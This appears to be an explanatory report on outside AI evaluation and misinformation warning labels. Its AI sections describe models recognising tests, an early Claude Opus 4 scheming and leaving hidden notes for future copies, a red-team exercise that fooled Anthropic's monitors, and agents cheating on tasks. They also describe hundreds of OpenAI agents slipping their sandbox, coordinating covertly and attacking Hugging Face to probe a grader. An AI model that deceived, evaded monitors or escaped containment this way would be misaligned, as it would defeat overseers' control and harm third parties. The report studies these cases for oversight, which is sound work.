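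### How late the checks arrive

The same 2024 study measured how long fact-checks took to appear for narratives on X, then called Twitter, that fact-checkers eventually covered. For 32% of them, the first fact-check took more than a week. The median check came three days after activity on the narrative peaked, when users had already published 79% of the posts about it. Activity had fallen before the check appeared, so the check can't have caused most of the fall.

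A late check can still correct the record for people who look the claim up, and it lets the platform label copies that appear afterwards. But if a claim about voting procedures appears two days before an election, a three-day delay is about as bad as no check.

### Community Notes and the missing 97%

Meta replaced fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which volunteer users write notes giving context for posts and others rate them. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

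Few proposed community notes are published. By September 2025, Meta's users had written 15,000 notes and Meta had published 900 of them, or 6%, according to EFCSN's *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on community notes* (2025). On X, where the system is older, the average note appears 65.7 hours after the post. Maldita.es' *Faster, trusted, and more useful* (2025) found that 85% of the proposed notes on X that cite independent fact-checkers are not visible on the post. Both organisations represent fact-checkers, who have an interest in these findings, but the figures for Meta's notes and for the delay on X came from Meta and other researchers.

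In September 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) presented an analysis by Indicator of how far notes had replaced fact-checkers' work. Indicator looked for a corrective note on every Instagram and X post that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. It found one on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

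In this sample, notes hardly ever appeared on the Instagram posts that one news agency's fact-checkers had found worth debunking. The sample contains only what the agency chose to check, so it can't show how well notes cover false posts in general. It also doesn't separate posts for which nobody proposed a note from posts on which the raters failed to agree.

Meta replied that the system is young and that it now labels twice as many US posts a day with notes as it did under the old programme. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the figures in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Meta's US users produced about 50,000 published notes in a year and a half, or roughly 90 a day, while in the EU Meta attached fact-checking labels to 49.34 million items in 2025 alone, or about 135,000 a day. The EU is a bigger market, and recent daily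 volumes of notes may be well above the average. Even so, Meta's claim looks plausible only if it left matched copies of posts out of its count for the old programme, and Mündges knows of no public US figures that would show whether it did. Mündges thinks matching is the most likely reason for the gap, because under the notes system each copy of a post needs its own note and round of ratings.

### Which models and which risks get examined

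AI evaluators have nothing like this matching. If a tester finds that one model leaks personal data, someone has to rerun the test on each of fifty other models to find out whether they do too. Shared software makes the reruns easier. METR released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at large scale, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The tester still needs access to every model and someone to read the results.

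METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies, all American. METR also regularly measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, but these measurements cover only public models and so exclude any that a company uses only internally. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a release late or skip it because of "limited capacity".

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed count of who tests what. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each source from zero to three for detail on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people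 who label data and moderate content. A zero meant that the source reported nothing on the subject, and a three meant that it gave enough detail to understand and interpret the result.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64 for how fully they described their tests. The scores don't measure the quality of the tests. Some of the gap probably comes from the method, since a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, whereas Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each subject. Even so, outsiders did the most thorough work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can study by querying a model. Hardly anyone covered the labour behind the models. Only about 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8%) mentioned it, and outsiders can't fill the gap because the developers hold the information.

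Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had shown earlier that they could do it. An employee of one developer told the researchers that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies therefore reported nothing. Anthropic and Mistral averaged zero here, while Meta averaged 2.75, largely because of older releases.

Outside evaluators mostly tested American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues attribute this to the models' popularity and call the result a systematic blind spot for models from elsewhere, though they concede that their own selection favoured well-known models. They left out joint work by companies with METR, Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute because it dealt with dangers such as biological weapons rather than their seven subjects. The two groups of evaluators therefore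 have little overlap. One group can spend weeks testing a model's hacking ability without the other ever testing how it treats Kiswahili speakers, for example.

The ability to run tests is unevenly spread among evaluators. Adan and colleagues classified the roles of all ten institutes in three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes, and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing or access to the models never achieved more than partial independence. Adding partners to an exercise may bring in more languages and tasks without adding anyone who could repeat the test the following year.

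### Days and people

A broad assessment takes far longer than the ten business days METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR's November study of Anthropic covered only one question and took about six months of one person's work. To study all four companies in the pilot at once, with two and a half people on each, METR would need ten people.

METR's measurement work draws on the same small pool of specialists. Its November 2026 update on the abilities of public models lists eleven contributors, and at least one of them, Nikola Jurkovic, also co-wrote the October review of Anthropic's risk report. Money alone would not remove this limit quickly, because AI companies also want to hire the people who can design hard tests for leading models.

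METR often states in its reports what it left out for this reason. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR examined whether the model could automate AI research or copy itself and evade control. It did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume that the evaluation covered both.

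### Tests that the best models have outgrown

Evaluators call a test *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it. The test can still identify weak models, but it no longer measures how capable the strong ones are. If a model solves 97 of 100 tasks, the estimate of its ability depends on three failures, and one of those may be a faulty question.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's model, gives only a rough estimate of what the model can do without writing out a chain of thought, because Astra came close to the ceiling of the test suite. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate for Astra ranges from 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons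 could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The wide range matters for safety because companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading chains of thought, and a model with an hour-long horizon could do more without being seen than one with an 8-minute horizon.

The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but evaluators then need to know how long those tasks take people. METR used to pay skilled people to complete many of its tasks, which becomes very expensive when a task takes weeks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

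METR also added tasks that computers can't grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. They did rate the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Tasks like these are hard to saturate, but their scores depend on the opinions of a few expert graders, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on them will remain difficult to establish.

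High scores can also be false. In its 2026 pilot, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Some runs that looked successful were cases of cheating. A benchmark may therefore understate a model's ability if it is saturated, or overstate it if agents cheat on its hard tasks, and staff have to spend time reading logs to tell which has happened.

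### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test than in real use because it can tell the difference. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, not far below the 0.92 of a human comparison group. Models and people both found tests easier to spot when the model was acting as an agent than when it was chatting. This is a problem for evaluators because the most serious risks involve agents.

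*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that a model can behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's chain of thought often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. When the researchers varied that awareness, covert actions became less frequent as it increased and more frequent as it decreased. They could not rule out that the training had worked partly by making the model better at noticing tests.

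A model's ability to recognise tests weakens good results more than bad ones, since the model may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. In 2026 METR searched incident reports for deceptive behaviours, including "unwanted metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will test or grade it. METR also gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and relied more on incidents from real work, some of which companies had reported to it privately. Records of real use avoid most of the problem because there is no test to recognise. But only the company has these records, so outside evaluators using the public interface have to make their tests look as much like ordinary use as possible.

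### When a result expires

METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered six months and applied only if progress stayed on trend. Few evaluations state how long their findings hold, though most need to. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's chart, the length of task leading models can complete has doubled every four months. At that pace, a task-length limit measured for the best model in January would be almost three times too low for the best model in July.

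METR examined the internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report* in February and March 2026 and published on May 19. By then some of the findings were at least seven weeks old, and METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. This is partly why it prefers repeated assessments of a whole company to a single test of each model on release. A company's internal systems change between releases, and a review tied to launches would miss those changes.

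Evaluators can't always retest a model. When METR updated its task suite in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. According to METR (2026), developers had withdrawn some of the others, some would have needed major changes to the testing software, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. Open-weight models stay available because anyone can download them, but users can also alter them. Testing the original version reveals little about a copy from which somebody has removed the safeguards.

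Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and treat the finding as void once any condition fails. They would have auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, do extra reviews in response to major releases and incidents, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. An outside evaluator can automate checks of a public interface, but to learn about changes inside the company it would need notice from the developer or a right to inspect.

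### Choosing what to test

Evaluators can't check everything, so what their results mean depends on how they chose what to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) is guided by a safety standard that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm to people. An evaluator with a small budget usually has to favour either the more likely harms or the more severe ones.

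| How the evaluator chooses | What a result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| By severity | Whether a very harmful outcome is possible, and sometimes that it is unlikely for now | How often ordinary failures occur |
| By number of users | How a product treats most of the people who rely on it | Risks from internal models and little-known ones |
| At random from real use | How common a failure is, with a known margin of error | Rare disasters and deliberate attacks |
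| After a change or incident | Whether an earlier finding still holds | Problems that no visible event brings to notice |

Of these, only random selection yields a rate. For its 2025 study of misinformation in four European countries, Science Feedback drew 500 posts per platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected. Professional fact-checkers then assessed them. If 10% of such a sample is misleading, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. Most of the posts came from keyword searches on topics such as health and migration, so the result describes only what people see on those topics.

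The same method is poor at ruling out rare events. If 500 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot contain no dangerous answer, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%, which is three divided by the sample size. On a service with a million conversations a day, that rate would still allow 6,000 dangerous answers a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean conversations. Someone who wants help with a weapon will also keep trying until something works, so their chance of getting a dangerous answer can be higher than the rate in randomly chosen conversations.

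For catastrophic risks, it makes sense for evaluators to first test how severe the harm could be, using the most capable model. If that model can't carry out an attack even with expert help, weaker ones probably can't either, and evaluators can skip them. This reasoning doesn't apply to safeguards. A cheaper model from a less careful company may be less capable but do more harm because it refuses fewer harmful requests.

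A sensible evaluator would probably spend most of its effort this way and keep a small part for random checks, which can find problems that nobody thought to list. Random checks are also harder to prepare for. A developer that knows the whole test in advance can train for it and neglect everything else, as carmakers have done with narrow crash tests.

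## What developers do with findings they receive before publication

An evaluator who finds a flaw usually tells the developer before anyone else. Computer security researchers have long done the same, because criminals can exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed.

### From report to retest

The evaluator sends the developer a description of the flaw, and an engineer uses it to try to reproduce the problem. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that worked for the evaluator may fail on the engineer's first attempt, and the engineer may have to run it many times to learn how often it succeeds. If the flaw is real, someone with authority over the product decides whether to repair it now, repair it later or leave it unrepaired. Someone should then test any repair.

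Retesting a fix is easy to skip. A filter trained on the ten prompts in a report may block all ten but miss an eleventh that uses the same trick. The original evaluator is well placed to try new variations but needs access again, often just before a launch. The model may also have changed since the first test. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial difference in ability between the early version of Claude Mythos Preview it first tested and the final version.

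A developer may repair a flaw simply because it doesn't want its product to hurt anyone. It also knows that the evaluator may publish, that a criminal could find the same flaw, and that a court might ask what the company did after the warning. It weighs all this against the time and money the repair would take. An extra filter may take an engineer a day, while retraining a model can take weeks and postpone the income from a launch. Private reports will therefore probably lead to many quick, inexpensive repairs and few slow, expensive ones.

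### Repairs after government tests

In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. The center had early access to the product and also tested it after release. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI at first believed that its other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. The center showed otherwise by combining the flaws with an attack that tricks the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day, although the center had no power to order a repair.

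The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change its software, and others led it to retrain its filters or adjust its enforcement. The institute tested the safeguards again as OpenAI strengthened them, and this is one of the few documented cases of an outside retest. But OpenAI did not publish the reports, so readers can't judge how serious the flaws were or whether every report led to a repair.

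Anthropic gave a similar account that month of both institutes' attacks on the software that screens Claude's conversations for dangerous content. It patched some weaknesses individually, but restructured its safeguards in response to another finding because blocking one example would have left similar attacks open. Restructuring probably took more work than patching, though Anthropic did not say that it delayed a launch.

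In a good private report, evaluators also tell the developer how much a flaw matters. In METR's exercise against Anthropic's internal monitoring, a researcher played a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent does much of its planning in its chain of thought, which a monitor can read, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

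### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either to customers or inside the company. When deception helped the model reach its goal, it schemed and deceived at rates that Apollo considered too high. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading software or left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

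Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the document that describes a model's tests at release. Anthropic said its own staff had seen similar behaviour in the early version, and attributed most of it to the model's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions, which the company had not yet corrected. It released a later version in May 2025. The system card gives Apollo's results only for the early version, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the correction worked.

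Apollo advised against releasing a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic was still training. People often cite this case as an evaluator telling a company not to release a model, but Anthropic did not ignore the advice by releasing the finished model. Because the version Apollo tested was unfinished, following the advice may have required very little of Anthropic. The same advice about the finished model a week before launch would have been a harder test of Apollo's influence.

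### Corrections to Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly concern the quality of an argument, so Anthropic can often respond by changing the text. The first review covered a trial report in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models had a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They described the report as practice for duties that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. Anthropic released METR's review alongside the report.

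METR reviewed the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, twice. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the February 11 version, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and supplied a revised version on March 3. METR (2026) expected the public report to follow that revision in content, if not word for word.

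METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report from February 2026. In that report, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff members to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

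METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report in May. One assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of the changes METR expected. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, so the expected changes did not resolve METR's main objection.

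METR recommended that readers use the original review. If an evaluator publishes only its opinion of the corrected text, readers can't see the company's mistakes, and the evaluator appears to have found little. Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed.

Companies also send comments to evaluators. In their October review of a different section of Anthropic's August report, Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes and improved part of their method after Anthropic's feedback. Some of this feedback is useful, since a company can spot factual errors that an outsider would miss, but it also lets the company argue for a gentler tone.

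### A disagreement over an early warning threshold

A more consequential question raised by Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was whether the company had crossed a threshold in its own policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this threshold as it stood in July. Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects improvement in its models' abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI's contribution, rather than growth in computing power or other resources, is a plausible cause.

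Anthropic's public position in August was that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold at that time.

METR's and Anthropic's figures were close. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Anthropic's own central estimate was just under two, which it had considered more likely to be too high than too low.

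The estimates in METR's own study range so widely that no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company this close to the threshold has to decide what to do without knowing whether it has crossed it. METR's reading seems closer to the threshold's purpose, because an early warning has to come before the company is certain, even though this reading would sometimes cause a false alarm. But the threshold is part of Anthropic's own policy, and METR could not declare that the company had crossed it.

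In the week METR published its review, Cotra reported that Anthropic had written in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's study or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had moved from "not yet" to "imminently" in about three months, and METR spent most of that time studying the company. METR may have influenced the change, but faster progress during those months could also explain it.

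### The Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but they used a shared software store to leave each other messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their discussions were mostly about the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents also found a way onto the internet and eventually attacked Hugging Face.

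OpenAI's own security monitoring detected unusual activity on July 19, and the company linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Two METR employees and one from Redwood arrived on July 29, after OpenAI had discovered the incident, and tried to establish what the agents had done and why.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to OpenAI totaling six days, though only two days were originally planned. In their first private report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the company invited them back. After their second report described gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of data, which increased the number of agent transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. The investigators revised their account substantially. Until the third visit, for instance, they thought "PHASEONE"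 was a stage of a project, when it was part of the name of an agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others.

The outside evaluators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the figure of 700 with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed the company's own analysis.

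The investigators could not read all of this material because many transcripts were millions of tokens (roughly, word fragments) long. They gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors and could not rule out that the model had misled them, though they did not notice it lying. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what individual agents were thinking.

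OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools in this type of training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

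OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards both to the incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It had announced the training pause before METR's report appeared. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, so they could not confirm in their report that the repairs worked.

OpenAI had received an earlier warning from its own staff. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that finding was. OpenAI later found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not been running it on these tests. An evaluator's private report can fail in the same way if the person who receives it doesn't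 pass it to someone who can stop the work.

### What the responses cost

| Cost to the developer | Documented case | Role of the outside finding |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected text | Anthropic's 2026 risk reports | METR's reviews accompanied revisions, but one main objection remained |
| A patch or redesigned safeguard | US and UK institutes' tests of OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies credited the institutes with finding the flaws |
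| Further training before release | Early version of Claude Opus 4 | Apollo's advice agreed with what Anthropic had already seen |
| Delayed training | OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI detected the incident itself and paused before METR published |
| An abandoned product | None | OpenAI shut away the main model involved, but had never meant to release it |

No evaluator's finding in these cases clearly caused a developer to delay a release or abandon a product. The evidence that findings influenced developers is strongest for patches, where the company identified the flaw, who found it and how it was fixed. The evidence is weaker for decisions that cost developers more, because those usually have several causes. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026.

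The months before the Hugging Face attack suggest that companies respond more to incidents than to warnings. METR's May warning about small rogue deployments applied to OpenAI, among others. Seven weeks later, OpenAI was still running these hacking tests without its chain-of-thought monitoring. The warning was general, so OpenAI had not refused a specific request. But it had the monitoring software and METR's published warning, and it required the monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company.

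Evaluators may hesitate to push for more burdensome responses, because recommending a six-month delay risks more of a developer's goodwill than reporting a bug. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

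### Cases that never become public

The published record probably overstates how often developers repair flaws reported to them privately. A company can safely describe a flaw it has repaired and gain a reputation for openness, but describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers and embarrass the company. Evaluators also want to show that their work gets results, since they need funding and further invitations.

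Some of evaluators' largest successes may also remain secret. A company that cancels a feature after a private warning has little reason to announce it, and one that delays a launch can give another explanation. The lack of documented cancellations is therefore only weak evidence that evaluators never cause them.

Without revealing technical details, companies and evaluators could publish how many serious findings the company received, how many it reproduced and repaired, and how many repairs an outsider retested. METR's *Updates* offers a partial precedent. It lists an October 2025 account of METR's recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for its downloadable model gpt-oss, together with OpenAI's follow-up.

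## How warning labels change what readers believe and share

Evaluators can also publish a finding and hope that readers act on it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with the warning labels that platforms attach to false posts. In most experiments, a label makes people less likely to believe or share a false headline. On real platforms, the benefit over a post's whole life is smaller, mainly because much of the audience has already seen the post by the time the label appears.

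### Martel and Rand's 21 experiments

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 online experiments with 14,133 participants. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) describes the design. All the participants were in the United States. In ten experiments they rated how accurate headlines were, and in the other eleven how likely they would be to share them. Each person saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no labels or labels on most of the false headlines.

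The warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, compared with the group that saw no labels.

Warning labels could work on average but still fail for the people who most need them. Americans on the political right share more false news and trust fact-checkers less, so labels that worked only on trusting readers would leave much of that sharing unchanged. Martel and Rand measured trust with eight questions they had first tested on a separate group of 1,000 people. *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that labels cut belief by around 20% among the quarter of participants with the lowest trust. For people with no trust in fact-checkers, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

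Martel and Rand offer several explanations for why labels affect even people who distrust fact-checkers. People may accept a particular rating while distrusting fact-checkers in general, or may trust the checkers' skill but not their choice of headlines. Some Republicans may overstate their distrust out of party loyalty. A label may also prompt readers to reread the headline and notice its flaws themselves, or make them worry about looking foolish if they share it. Among the most distrustful, sharing fell by more than belief, which fits the worry about reputation. This evidence is weak, though, because the two figures come from different experiments.

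All of these results are based on answers to survey questions. Participants looked at each headline because researchers had asked them to, and nobody they knew would see what they "shared". Rand also disclosed that Meta and Google had funded some of his other work.

### What makes a label stronger or weaker

The size of the effect depends on how a platform implements the label and what content it labels, as Martel and Rand (2023) concluded in an earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*.

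Vague wording seems to weaken a label. A reader can easily take "disputed", for example, to mean only that somebody disagrees. Twitter put that tag, which Facebook had first used, on some posts during the 2020 US elections. Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022), in *Twitter's Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, showed 318 Americans ten true headlines, ten false ones with the tag and ten false ones without it. Participants believed the tagged falsehoods as much as the untagged ones. The tag made Democrats less willing to share false headlines but made no difference to Republicans. The tagged and untagged headlines were different, so the study could have missed a small effect on belief. Zhang, a journalism researcher at the University of Iowa, also found that Twitter's labels had no direct effect on the credibility of a false post about immigration or on people's willingness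 to share it.

The effect of a clear label also depends on what it tells viewers. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two large experiments on misleading images made with AI. Warning labels generally reduced belief and stated willingness to share. Viewers learned from a notice that AI had made the image, but this did not necessarily make them less likely to engage with it.

Readers trust a label more when it comes with reasons. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated how trustworthy they found several kinds of fact-check on a scale from 0 to 1. A bare flag from experts scored 0.59, a bare flag from other users 0.57, and a written note explaining the error 0.63. Supporters of Donald Trump gave the written notes 0.58, and supporters of Joe Biden gave them 0.68.

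The evidence on who should issue the warning is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites an experiment in which labels credited to fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels credited to news media, the public or AI. But *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with claims about homelessness, found that checks by ordinary users reduced confidence in false claims as much as checks by experts did.

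The best time to show a label depends on its purpose. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people "true" and "false" tags before, during or after they read each headline. When asked about the same headlines a week later, people who had seen the tags after reading judged them most accurately. To stop someone from sharing a post, though, the platform has to show the label before they share it.

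The effects of a single correction often fade within days or weeks, according to *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* followed people for two weeks and found that warnings helped briefly before partisan bias returned. Repeating a warning on new posts does not seem to weaken its effect quickly, at least over a few sessions. *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation* (Lazard, Avendaño-Galdamez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 294 people who had had cancer or cared for someone with it. In each of five sessions, participants scrolled through a simulated feed of 80 posts, two of which made false claims about treatment. Prompts increased their stated willingness to report those posts in every session.

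Lazard and colleagues also made their warning hard to miss, placing it on the post's image with a warning triangle. They told readers to click the flag below if they wanted to report the post. Readers flagged 26% of the false posts with this warning and 12% of those without one. They "liked" 1% with the warning and 10% without. A second version added that 47 or 48 other people had already flagged the post, and the app told readers who saw this version that it would remove posts with 50 flags until it had verified them. These readers flagged 38% of the false posts, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

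### The fear that labels backfire

According to Lees and colleagues, Facebook later dropped its "disputed" flag, partly because it feared the flag would backfire and strengthen belief in the false story. Psychologists had suggested two ways this could happen. People might defend a false belief harder when a correction threatens their political identity. And because a correction has to repeat the false claim, readers might later remember the claim but forget that it was false.

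The first idea comes largely from a 2005 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. When they corrected the belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, conservatives believed it more. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test in 2006. *Processing political misinformation*, which recounts this history, found no such backfire in its own two experiments. Martel and Rand's results are consistent with this, since even people with no trust in fact-checkers believed the labelled headlines less.

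There is also little evidence for the second idea. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished study of a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts.

A more common problem is that corrections only partly work. People often keep reasoning from a false claim after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes considerable evidence for this effect.

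Labels can have other drawbacks. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, in which fact-checks and similar measures also made people more suspicious of true information. Labelling some false posts may also change how readers judge the unlabelled ones. Neither problem means that labels strengthened belief in the claims they were attached to, so Facebook's fear was probably exaggerated.

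### From surveys to real platforms

In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European election campaign, and let them share the statements on their own Facebook pages. This came closer to real behaviour than most surveys do. Fact-checks reduced sharing by about 45%, and the reduction was similar whether the researchers made users view the fact-check or only offered it. Each extra click required to share a statement also reduced sharing substantially, so a platform can reduce sharing of a false post even without persuading readers that it is false.

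The best evidence on how labels work on a live platform comes from Community Notes on X, because X publishes its notes and ratings. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which users had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The study compared each of these posts, over the 48 hours after its note appeared, with a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes were never displayed. It chose the weights to closely match the pace at which the post had gained views, likes, replies and reposts before its note appeared.

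| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

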